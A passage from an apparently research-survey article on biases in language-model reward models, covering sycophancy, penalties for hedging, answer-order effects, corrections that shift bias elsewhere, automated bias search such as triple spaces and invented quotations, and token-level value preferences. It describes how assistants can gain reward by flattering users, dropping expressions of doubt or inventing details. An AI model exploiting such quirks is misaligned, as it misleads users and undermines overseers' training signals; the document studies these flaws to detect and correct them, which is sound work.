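They also showed that a small amount of data can create a formatting bias. They started with a preference dataset of up to 71,600 pairs and removed every response that contained the feature being tested, either bold text or lists. They then added pairs in which only the preferred response had the feature. When these made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, the resulting reward model favoured bold text in 88% of test pairs, up from 57.5%. The same share of list pairs raised the figure for lists from 51% to 77.5%, and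 a share of 0.14% raised it to 71.5%. The added pairs might have less effect in an ordinary dataset, which could also contain pairs where only the rejected response had the feature.

### Agreement and flattery

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. They fitted a statistical model to find which features predicted the human choice. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, though no single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen.

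The same researchers tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They compared it with a version in which only the prompt changed, so that each response appeared in a dialogue where the user explicitly asks for the truth. Best-of-N sampling produced less truthful responses with the original version than with the modified one. The preference model could therefore identify more truthful responses than the ones it favoured by default.

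Agreeing with a user is not a fault when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade both how far responses agreed with a user's claim and whether the claim deserved agreement. The 41,783 graded examples come from three human preference datasets. In each, people more often preferred the response that agreed more with the user, by modest margins of 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (where users vote on anonymous models) and 1.5 in Community Alignment (which collects judgements from five countries).

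Much of this preference was for agreeing with valid claims. When those claims were factual, the margin was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. But Chatbot Arena voters also favoured agreement with invalid claims about moral or personal matters, by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly disfavoured it. A reward model that copied the Chatbot Arena voters perfectly would pass a test based on their votes and still be sycophantic. Even when labels favour agreement for good reasons, a reward model may learn from them to score agreement highly in general.

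Fein and colleagues avoided this problem by using factual questions. They added a sentence in which the user suggests an answer, and kept only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models switched to it in 24% to 63% of cases. DeBERTa had the highest rate, but AllenAI-Llama-8B, a newer model, still switched in 58% of cases. Sycophancy has therefore persisted in reward models built well after Sharma and colleagues described it.

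For matters of opinion, human votes may be the best standard available. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for flattery with questions such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Their reward models chose the flattering response slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with the human majority about which response was better on 40.6% of the pairs. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering response in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

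### Confidence, answer order and writing style

People may reasonably prefer a plain correct answer to a hedged one, so a lower score for hedging is not always a bias. Fein and colleagues propose that scores should follow this order:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct but hedged) ≥ r(wrong but hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

Across four question sets, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer made it win 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, against a plainly stated wrong one. Skywork-Llama-8B had the best RewardBench 2 accuracy of the five models, at 89.4%, yet on mathematics questions it preferred the hedged correct answer to the plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it chose the hedged one 0.7% of the time. An assistant trained on such scores would earn more reward by leaving out its doubts, especially when it was wrong.

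The order in which a question lists its possible answers should never matter, so any effect of order is a bias. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option around and found an effect in all five reward models. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models tended to favour the first. The size of the effect depended heavily on the task. When the options appeared in an ordinary sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on mathematics questions changed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last, but its accuracy on the BigBench question set did not change.

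Fein and colleagues also tested for a preference for the writing style of particular language models. For each of 4,800 responses, they compared the probability that one language model assigned to the text with the median from nine others. A response to which Llama assigns an unusually high probability, for example, presumably reads like Llama's own writing. On average, this measure correlated weakly with reward, at 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute size, but the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. This evidence is weaker than that from the other tests because the analysis did not control for the quality of the responses. It also pooled scores from 2,400 different prompts, and scores for different prompts are not strictly comparable.

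### Correcting known biases

Early attempts to correct length bias could make reward models less accurate. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Another of their training variants halved the correlation without reducing accuracy, so the loss depends on the method.

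Zhang and colleagues found the same with formatting. Deleting every pair that contained bold text or lists removed 57% of their data, and accuracy on the hard chat questions in RewardBench fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. They did better by training a network with two outputs, one for the effect of formatting and one for quality independent of it. The share of pairs in which the network preferred bold text fell from 89% to 54.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy. This worked only after they grouped the formatted examples together in training, because bold text was so rare that most batches contained none.

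Fein and colleagues corrected finished reward models without retraining them. Their method uses the network's internal activity, so it goes beyond behavioural analysis. To correct for length, they average the internal states that the reward model produces for padded answers and subtract the average for concise ones. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that stands for padding. They then remove that direction from each new internal state h before the network turns it into a score:

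h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Setting α = 1 removes the state's entire component along p. This works well if a bias lies mostly along one direction that carries little else of value. Length came close to meeting this condition, and the correction closed most of the gap between concise and padded answers for three of the four newer models, although the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. The average penalty for hedging fell from 22.6 points to around zero. The correction for answer order helped some models and barely changed others.

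The corrections had little effect on accuracy on RewardBench 2. Mean accuracy was 70.1% before correction, 69.3% after the length or order correction, and 70.1% after the hedging correction. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost more than the average with the length correction, falling from 79.8% to 77.9%. Fein and colleagues used a lenient statistical test to show that accuracy held up, allowing for a loss of up to five points.

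The same method did not fix sycophancy. On BigBench, the correction made Skywork-Qwen-8B switch less often from a right answer to the user's wrong one (16.0% of the time, down from 36.5%), but also less often from a wrong answer to the user's right one (16.8%, down from 57.0%). The direction for agreeing with the user apparently carries useful information too. Fein and colleagues also doubt that removing one direction could correct the preference for particular writing styles, which they think arises from several sources that vary with the prompt.

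In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) report more success with sycophancy. Their method changes the weights that turn the reward model's internal state into a score. Since the score is a weighted sum, removing a direction from the weights has the same effect as removing it from the state, so the basic operation is the same as Fein and colleagues'. But BiasReducer learns a separate correction for each of several attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, and limits the strength of each to keep the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference data within a fixed limit. For a new dataset, it selects the corrections for the attributes that most affect the scores.

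On three benchmarks designed to expose bias, this raised the average accuracy of five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8%, from 32.8% to 50.8% and from 67.0% to 73.9%. Liu and colleagues also trained two small assistants on the scores of a corrected reward model. Compared with training on the original scores, this lowered the assistants' sycophancy, as rated by a language model, from 0.08 to 0.04 for one and from 0.11 to 0.03 for the other. Rated quality rose for the first and hardly changed for the second. These results don't contradict those of Fein and colleagues, because the ratings don't measure whether the assistants became less willing to agree with users who were right.

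Correcting biases can also create new errors. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models further on pairs in which the rejected response exaggerated an attribute such as vagueness or jargon. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with large improvements for those two attributes, and RewardBench accuracy barely changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not favoured these two attributes more than people did, so training against them increased the disagreement.

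In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe a less visible failure, in which correcting a reward for one bias leads training to exploit another. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama assistant with the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B and subtracted points for every token. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the assistant's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Hedges add tokens and reward models tend to score them low, so dropping them is an easy way to shorten an answer.

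Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so the penalty would have looked successful in a narrower evaluation. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can be used to reliably tell a successful correction from one that shifts the problem elsewhere, because the outcome also depends on the assistant being trained. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two different assistants, or to select from their responses, and then checking length, confidence and sycophancy together. They surveyed 30 published works on corrections, including the one by Fein and colleagues, and none reported enough to rule out such a shift.

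## Automated search for biases nobody has named

Testing a reward model against a list of attributes can show whether it has a suspected bias, but it can't find one that nobody thought to list. For example, one highly ranked reward model gives some answers a higher score when they have three spaces between words instead of one, a bias that people would probably not think to list.

Two methods published in 2026 use language models to propose attributes that might affect a reward model's scores, then test the proposals on rewritten responses. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) looks for attributes that raise scores across many prompts on one topic but that a judge dislikes. RewardExplainer (He et al., 2026) trains a small language model to explain individual comparisons, then groups the explanations into general preferences.

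### A definition that a program can check

For Wang and colleagues, an attribute is a feature that a phrase can describe and that a response either has or lacks. The bias strength of an attribute A, written R(A), is the average change in reward across counterfactual pairs, the same causal effect that Reber and colleagues estimate. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, only picks one of the two versions or declares a tie, so the measure of its preference is a win rate:

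J(A) = (pairs in which the judge picks the version with the attribute + half of the ties) / all pairs

If the judge picks the version with the attribute in 20 of 100 pairs and calls 10 pairs ties, the win rate is 0.25. The attribute is a bias if the reward model prefers it on average (R(A) > 0) and the judge's win rate for it is below one half (J(A) < 0.5).

This definition covers preferences in the wrong direction, but not those that are only too strong. On questions about debugging Python code, ending the answer with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9 points. The judge's win rate was exactly 0.50, so the phrase doesn't count as a bias, even though an assistant could raise its reward by adding it.

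### The search loop

Wang and colleagues studied Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters that led RewardBench 2 at the time. Lamparth and colleagues used the same model, called Skywork-Llama-8B above, in their length-penalty experiment. Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics by hand, such as Python debugging, medical advice and requests to affirm a conspiracy theory, and had language models write user prompts for each.

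The search covered each topic separately because a preference may exist on only one topic. A check on known formatting biases supports this: adding a list to a response changed the score by only 0.02 on average over a broad mixture of prompts, but by 2.30 when users wanted a how-to guide.

For each topic, the search runs as follows:

1. **Propose.** Six open language models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model reads several answers to the same prompt alongside their scores and proposes attributes that might account for the differences.
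2. **Rewrite.** A rewriter, GPT-5-mini, adds each proposed attribute to a sample of responses and changes as little else as possible.
3. **Score.** The reward model scores both versions, and the judge compares them.
4. **Keep the best trade-offs.** The program favours attributes for which no rival has both a higher bias strength and a lower judge win rate.
5. **Vary.** A language model writes four variations of each surviving attribute, and the loop returns to the second step.

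Wang and colleagues did not tell the model making the first proposals that it was looking for flaws in a reward model, because they feared it would repeat biases described in its training data. They also reversed the scores they showed it and asked what the "low-scoring" answers had in common, to steer it towards features that people might dislike.

Each run tested 320 attributes in all. It started with 64, kept 16 after each of the first four rounds and ended with 10. The researchers then tested the remaining attributes on new prompts, using three rewriters from different companies (GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast). Finally, they removed duplicates and any attributes they thought people would not mind.

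### What the search found in Skywork-V2-8B

The search produced 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics. Wang and colleagues tested these on prompts not used in the search. They counted a candidate as confirmed if it had a statistically significant effect on both the reward and the judge's choices with at least two of the three rewriters. Ten of the 17 met this standard. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the three rewriters.

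| Topic | Confirmed attribute | Change in reward | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Quotes a named official or agency without a citation | +1.10 to +1.29 | 0.08–0.18 |
| The model's consciousness | Explains abstract terms in brackets | +1.47 to +2.16 | 0.26–0.39 |
| The model's consciousness | Claims to "continuously learn" | +0.57 to +0.95 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Political opinions | Opens by claiming to be an objective, unbiased AI | +1.16 to +1.33 | 0.36–0.41 |
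| Political opinions | Has triple spaces between words | +1.00 to +1.27 | 0.02 |
| Conspiracy theories | Calls the user's vigilance responsible scepticism | +0.24 to +1.05 | 0.09–0.36 |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggests a mental health professional if the topic causes distress | +2.46 to +3.20 | 0.17–0.26 |
| Conspiracy theories | Encourages the user to document observations | −0.17 to +2.08 | 0.11–0.55 |
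| Unethical requests | Adds a checklist for reporting the behaviour | +0.58 to +2.07 | 0.12–0.33 |
| Unethical requests | Describes mistakes that get people caught | +0.12 to +1.87 | 0.21–0.57 |

The evidence is weaker for two candidates, documenting observations and mistakes that get people caught. For each, only one of the three rewriters produced pairs in which the reward model clearly preferred the attribute and the judge clearly did not. Both candidates passed because the statistical test treats the reward model and the judge separately, so the evidence about the reward model could come from two rewriters and the evidence about the judge from a different two.

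In four of the seven, the reward model's preference did not hold up, and in all four the effect was largest with GPT-5-mini, the rewriter that had guided the search. The most extreme case was the use of long, multi-sentence bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos. GPT-5-mini's rewrites raised the reward by 6.37, but the other two rewriters' raised it by only 0.27 and 0.99. The search had probably selected in part for the way GPT-5-mini makes such edits.

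Some confirmed attributes may also be special cases of a simpler preference. In several of the published pairs, the original response is a bare refusal such as "I can't help with that", and the rewriter adds a sentence about seeking support or about how people get caught. The reward model may favour almost any sentence that makes a refusal less abrupt. Adding an irrelevant but harmless sentence to the same refusals would test this. It is also debatable whether suggesting professional help to a distressed user is undesirable, so the label "bias" depends a good deal on the judge.

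### Triple spaces

The triple-space attribute began with an accident. One of the sampled answers about politics contained a typo, and the language model proposed typos as an attribute. Variation did the rest:

| Step | Attribute | Change in reward | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
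| 3 | Three spaces instead of one | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The first two versions lowered the reward. The search probably kept them because the judge almost never preferred them, which left them among the best trade-offs. A search guided by reward alone might have dropped this line before it reached spacing.

These figures come from small batches of prompts. On the final test, the effect was larger (+1.00 to +1.27), and the judge preferred the triple-spaced version in only about 2% of pairs. This is also the cleanest counterfactual pair in the study because the words stay the same.

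The preference for triple spaces varies by topic. When Wang and colleagues tested it on all 20 topics, the score rose clearly on 11, fell on seven and hardly moved on two. The largest rise was for conspiracy theories, at +2.37, and the largest fall was for workplace emails, at −3.68. Triple spaces also lowered the score of Python code, mathematical solutions and explanations of scientific concepts. An average over all topics would have hidden most of this variation. Nobody has explained why the preference exists. An assistant that never writes triple spaces might never learn to exploit it.

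### Invented details and the model's own consciousness

The made-up quotations are more worrying, because assistants do invent things. One prompt asks whether a newspaper printed a correction to an election poll. In the original response, the assistant says only that it can't provide information about specific articles. The rewritten version adds the quotation "That's false" and attributes it to the editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe".

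Wang and colleagues suspected that the quotations were one case of a wider preference. Before looking at the test results, they wrote a broader attribute by hand, covering specific invented details and subtly false information about the fictitious event. Adding it raised the reward by 2.52 on average, about twice as much as adding a quotation, while the judge's win rate was 0.156. The rewriter had instructions to leave the length about the same and to keep refusals as refusals, so the rise should not come from turning refusals into answers. The researchers speculate that such preferences help explain why RLHF can make assistants more convincing without making them more accurate. The case also shows that the search may return a narrow description of a broad bias, so somebody still has to read the examples.

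One of the 20 topics was the model's own consciousness, identity and experience, and it produced three candidates, two of which appear in the table above. The bracketed explanations add phrases such as "(no first-person awareness)" to a response that denies having subjective experiences, mostly repeating what it has already said. The claim to "continuously learn" is more substantive because it concerns what the system can do. In one published example, the original response correctly says that the model can't learn from conversations after they end, so claiming otherwise would mislead users.

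The third candidate, technical vocabulary from cognitive psychology, was not confirmed. The judge preferred responses without it, but the reward model strongly favoured it only when GPT-5-mini did the rewriting (+2.22, against +0.42 and +0.24 with the other two rewriters). None of the three candidates concerns claims of consciousness or wishes to continue operating, so the search provides no evidence about how the reward model scores such statements.

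### How much the search misses

A search can find real biases and still miss most of them. To measure this, Wang and colleagues planted biases and checked whether the proposal step named them. They chose three attributes that a simple text pattern can detect: opening with a phrase like "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and lists. They used the same model as both the reward model under study and the judge. Whenever the attribute was present, they added a fixed bonus to the reward model's score and subtracted the same amount from the judge's. They also added random noise to both scores.

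The proposal step could name the planted attribute even when the bonus was very small compared with the noise. If the scores carried almost no information about the attribute, the language model must have proposed it for another reason, probably because it is a conspicuous feature of the text. Separating real preferences from guesses would then depend mostly on the later scoring steps.

The step's success depended heavily on how often the attribute occurred in the sampled answers. It worked best when some answers had the attribute and some lacked it, and did poorly when nearly all or nearly none had it. None of the sampled political answers had triple spaces, so that attribute could only have emerged through variation.

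Wang and colleagues conclude that their search has probably not missed any obvious and pervasive biases. That is fair for surface features like the three they planted. But those three are well-known habits of assistants, which a language model might guess without looking at the scores. The test also covered only the first step of the search, with ten trials per condition. It therefore doesn't measure how often the full search finds a strange preference.

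To test whether repeated variation helps, the researchers also compared the five-round search with a three-round search and with a single round that tested a large batch at once. Each search tried 320 attributes per topic. On the six topics that produced results, the five-round search generally found more and stronger biases, and the single round did worst. They ran each version only once, so the ranking is tentative.

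### Training a model to explain comparisons

Wang and colleagues have to repeat their search for every topic, and the judge accounts for most of the cost. Once trained, RewardExplainer takes a prompt and two scored responses and outputs behaviours that may explain the difference in scores, without any new rewriting.

He et al. first had GPT-4o write explanations for 4,825 comparisons and trained small language models (4 to 12 billion parameters) to imitate those explanations. At this stage the explanations only have to sound plausible.

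The next stage tests them. The small model proposes several explanations for each of 4,000 comparisons. A rewriter adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes the behaviour from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. An explanation passes only if both changes go the right way:

r(lower response with behaviour added) > r(lower response)

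r(higher response with behaviour removed) < r(higher response)

In one comparison, a user asked which of three animals are predators and which are prey. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B scored a labelled list at 5.1 and a single sentence at 1.4. One explanation was that the list scored higher because it "uses bullet points or labels for clarity". Adding these to the sentence raised its score by 1.21 and removing them from the list lowered its score by 0.78, so the explanation passed this test.

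He and colleagues then pair explanations that passed with ones that failed, and train the small model to produce the first kind more often and the second less often. They use direct preference optimisation, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They label the pairs using scores from the reward model they want to explain.

To evaluate the result, they generated three explanations for each of 300 new comparisons and repeated the two-way test with a different rewriter. The table shows the share of explanations from the 4-billion-parameter explainer that passed in both directions.

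| Reward model | Contrastive explanations | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer before feedback | RewardExplainer after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.1% | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | 23.1% | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

Imitating GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4o itself, and the improvement came from the feedback. The gain is robust but not always large. On RM-Mistral-7B, three training runs with different random seeds averaged 43.8%, only about six points above GPT-4o.

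The comparison is somewhat unfair to Jiang and colleagues' method, contrastive explanations. GPT-4o had to choose three of the method's 15 fixed attributes for each comparison, and a broad attribute like "clarity" is hard to add or remove with a small edit. The method was also designed for a different purpose, to find which changes would reverse a preference.

### What it means that half the explanations fail

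The two-way test is lenient in that it counts any change in the right direction, however small. If edits moved scores up or down at random, half the explanations would pass each part and about a quarter would pass both. The 48% pass rate is therefore better than chance, but some passes are probably luck.

A test can also fail because the explanation is wrong, because the rewriter made the edit badly, or because the score depends on several interchangeable behaviours, so that removing one makes little difference. Contrastive explanations passed the adding test only 27% of the time and the removing test 28%. Clumsy edits that lowered every score would have made the removing test easier to pass, so they can't explain both low pass rates. Many of these failures probably happened because the attribute didn't clearly distinguish the two responses, or because the rewriter couldn't find a suitable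 edit.

He and colleagues also gave a language model the two responses and one explanation, and asked which response should score higher if nothing else mattered. With RewardExplainer's explanations for FsfairX, the language model picked the same response as the reward model 91.6% of the time, compared with 74.6% with GPT-4o's explanations. Most of RewardExplainer's explanations therefore describe a real difference between the responses and get its direction right. But only about half pass the test of whether that difference affects the score, because a feature can reliably accompany high scores without causing them.

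Even a passing result can overstate how well an explanation accounts for the original comparison. In one example, a user asks whether a MacBook has three legs or four. Adding a clarification to the lower-scoring answer, which had said four, raised its score by 5.56. Removing the clarification from the higher-scoring answer lowered its score by only 0.33. The added clarification probably also corrected the false answer, but the test counts both changes equally as evidence.

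Until it has been through the two-way test, each RewardExplainer explanation is therefore a hypothesis about as likely to fail as to pass, which makes it more useful for deciding what to test than as a substitute for the test.

### From explanations to biases

To find general preferences, He et al. collected explanations for 100 comparisons scored by RM-Mistral-7B and merged similar ones until 15 remained. Some describe features of good answers, such as breaking a process into ordered steps or pointing out a false premise. Others are more doubtful, such as friendly and validating conversation. Several conflict, since the list includes a preference for plain answers without digression but also preferences for broader context and for extra explanation that adds little. Such a list can't predict how the reward model will score a new response without a bias strength for each preference and some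 account of when each applies.

To identify biases, they used human preference labels instead of a judge. They took 50 comparisons and kept an explanation only if it passed the two-way test and the reward model disagreed with the human label. For RM-Mistral-7B, this left six suspected biases:

- padding an answer with extra words
- polished or prestigious language
- repeating the user's own context
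- broadening the scope beyond the question
- more decisive wording
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

The edits can be tiny. In the example of decisive wording, "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "You should expect around 70% accuracy".

These biases are more specific than "length" or "confidence", but most belong to familiar families, perhaps partly because of how RewardExplainer was trained. He and colleagues included training data built to display known forms of reward hacking, and their prompt for eliciting GPT-4o's explanations named possible shortcuts, including unnecessary length, formatting, prestige language, confidence and validation. RewardExplainer isn't restricted to a fixed list, but it learned from explanations written with the kind of hints that Wang and colleagues withheld.

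### Using the discoveries to correct reward models

He and colleagues then tried to train the biases away. They inserted each suspected bias into rejected responses from an existing preference dataset and left the preferred responses unchanged. They used GPT-4o to check that the preferred response was still better. For each reward model, they mixed the resulting 528 to 811 pairs with an equal number of ordinary pairs and trained the model further. They trained a control version on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks that test resistance to bias.

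| Reward model | Benchmark | Original | More ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

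In the control, adding only ordinary data produced at least 60% of the improvement on RewardHackBench for every reward model. The targeted data made a clearer difference on JudgeBiasBench for FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B, but very little for the newer Skywork model, which started from a higher level. Skywork's accuracy on the sycophancy questions in RewardHackBench fell from 79.5% to 77.1%. On JudgeBench, which measures general accuracy, FsfairX gained 1.7 points, RM-Mistral-7B lost 1.3 and Skywork lost 0.4.

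The discovered biases are thus useful training material for some reward models. It is unknown whether the correction would improve an assistant, because each of these measurements uses a fixed set of responses, and Lamparth and colleagues proved that such evidence is insufficient.

### Judges, rewriters and small edits

The search by Wang and colleagues can only find biases that the judge dislikes. If the judge shares the reward model's preference for an attribute, the win rate stays above 0.5 and the search discards the attribute. Flattery is an obvious risk, given what Bharadwaj and colleagues found about such judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did object to praising a conspiracy theorist's vigilance, so it doesn't approve of all flattery, but nobody has measured which biases it misses.

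*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of search to judges. A larger language model inserts known biases into wrong answers, and the judge under study compares these with right answers and explains its choices. The larger model reads the judge's explanations for its wrong choices and proposes new biases. It keeps those that raise the judge's error rate when inserted into another set of wrong answers. This produced 14 to 48 biases for each of seven open models, including a preference for novelty and for answers that match the source text word for word. The counts are generous because a bias was kept if it raised the error rate at all.

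Lai and colleagues also built a harder test from 1,178 pairs in which the wrong answer contains such a bias. Four of five strong judges did no better than guessing, and GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time. The researchers selected pairs that had misled another model, so error rates on ordinary comparisons are much lower. The judge in a reward model search also has an easier task when the two versions differ only in spacing. For subtler attributes, these results are a good reason to check the judge's choices against people's.

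The human labels used by He and colleagues avoid the blind spots of AI judges but introduce those of the labellers. A reward model's disagreement with a human label also doesn't show that the behaviour in the explanation caused the disagreement.

Both methods also depend on rewriters. Wang and colleagues usually compare an original response with a single rewrite, so they lack the protection against side effects that double rewriting gives. Using three rewriters helps, and when GPT-5-mini graded edits on whether they changed only what was necessary, it gave more than 95% of them a 9 or 10 out of 10. But it had written a third of those edits itself. When two rewriters added the same attribute to the same response, the changes in reward correlated at only about 0.5. The result for a single pair therefore depends heavily on the rewriter, and averages over many pairs are safer.

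The search is also only partly open-ended. Wang and colleagues replaced a list of attributes with a list of topics, and 13 of their 20 topics produced no candidates. Their instructions also discourage attributes that would require major changes to a response, and He and colleagues ask for behaviours that one could add or remove "with a small edit". This restriction makes it easier to isolate each attribute's effect, but it favours phrases, formats and single sentences over qualities of the whole response, such as sound reasoning, a fair choice of which considerations to raise, or leaving a decision to the user.

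## Which values and whose opinions score highly

To find out which values and opinions a reward model favours, researchers usually compare its scores for whole answers to questions about them, instead of making small edits to an answer. Some also turn existing tests of stereotypes and moral judgement into preference pairs.

If a reward model scores "freedom" above every other answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, that result covers only one word after one prompt. Showing that the model values freedom would take evidence from many prompts. Even that evidence would not show that the model rewards behaviour expressing the value, such as laying out a user's options instead of choosing for them.

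### Scoring every possible one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced exhaustive token search. Tokens are the units of text a language model reads, which include words, word fragments, punctuation, emoji and pieces of computer code. The researchers had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama 3 scored about 128,000 answers each, and models built on Google's Gemma 2 scored about 256,000. Nine of the ten models came from the top twenty on RewardBench, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters.

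The method doesn't require a list of suspected preferences or a rewriter. Every answer is one token long and follows the same prompt, so differences in length or in the question can't explain why some answers score higher than others. But the method can't handle answers much longer than one token, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers.

The table compares two reward models from the same developer, known as Ray2333.

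| | Built on Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | Built on Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest scores | "LOVE", "felicity", "sonder", "wonder", "HOPE", "bliss" | "freedom", "LOVE", "LIFE", "CONNECTION", "imagination", "opportunity" |
| Among the lowest scores | Words for rape and murder, "Hitler", "ransomware", slurs against Black, gay and disabled people | Fragments of code such as ".assertFalse", "jihadists", "homosexuals" |

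("Sonder" is a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.)

The contrast between the highest-scoring answers fits a wider pattern described in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, in which Llama-based reward models favour "agency" and Gemma-based ones favour "communion". Christian and colleagues suggest that the lowest scores reflect training for harmlessness in the Gemma-based model and training for helpfulness in the Llama-based one. That is plausible but hard to check, because developers document their training data poorly. A low score for a code fragment is not evidence about values, because a code fragment is a bad answer to the question.

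### Asking for the best and the worst

Christian and colleagues repeated the search with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". "Best" gave nearly the same scores as "greatest". "Worst" raised the scores of negative words, as it should, but didn't simply reverse the ranking. Non-committal answers such as "depends" and "impossible" scored well on both positive and negative questions, and many tokens scored badly on both. The score therefore reflects both how good a thing is according to the reward model and whether the word is a suitable reply.

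The researchers also tested whether a prompt's framing affected how reward models scored positive and negative words. Using a published list of words rated for emotional tone, they measured how steeply scores rose or fell with tone among positive words and among negative words. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing, eight of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. Nine did so when it asked for the best thing. When it asked for the worst thing, five distinguished more sharply among negative words.

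Christian and colleagues compare this with people, who pay more attention to good features when choosing an option and to bad features when rejecting one. They suggest that asking labellers which response is better may make reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses. This is worth testing, but the evidence is weak. Only half the models showed the reversal, and when a question asks for something good, negative words may score alike because they are all equally wrong.

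Common words also tended to score higher. This held in all ten models for the "best" question, eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". But positive words are more common in English, and after the researchers controlled for tone, the pattern held in two, five and eight models respectively. The preference for common words is well supported for "worst" but inconsistent for the other two questions. The researchers compare it to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like what they have encountered often, and suspect that it comes from the base model. Part of it may simply be that rare words are often technical terms, which make odd answers to any of these questions.

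### Comparison with human rankings

To compare the reward models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items from Wikipedia (things, people or concepts) and asks "Which do you rank higher?" About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million comparisons of more than 7,000 items, which the site turns into a ranking with the Elo system from chess. The researchers used the reward models to score the same items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

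Kendall's rank correlation measures agreement between two rankings as the share of item pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking. Ignoring ties, two reward models therefore ordered about 78% of pairs the same way on average, and a reward model and the human ranking about 65%, compared with 50% by chance.

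Five of the ten reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and ArmoRM ranked the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first. Human users ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank among the reward models was 320. The models and users agreed even less about the lowest-ranked items. Users ranked "The Holocaust" last, while most of the reward models ranked it substantially higher.

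The figure of 0.29 doesn't measure how well reward models capture human values, because the users were volunteers who saw pictures and answered a different question. Somebody might rank gravity very high because life depends on it, but not think it's a good answer to "What is the greatest thing ever?" The number of comparisons per item also ranged from six to more than 3,000. The figure of 0.55 is more informative because all ten reward models had the same task. Reward models that do similarly well on a benchmark can still rank things quite differently, so developers shouldn't treat them as interchangeable.

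### Low scores for the names of groups

The largest gaps between users and reward models involved sex and identity. "Human sexual activity" ranked 45th among users and 5,913th on average among reward models. "Black people" ranked about 203rd among users and 6,591st among reward models. Christian and colleagues suspect that such terms appear mostly in rejected responses in the training data, so reward models learn to give any mention of them a low score. Hate-speech detectors similarly flag harmless sentences containing words like "Muslim".

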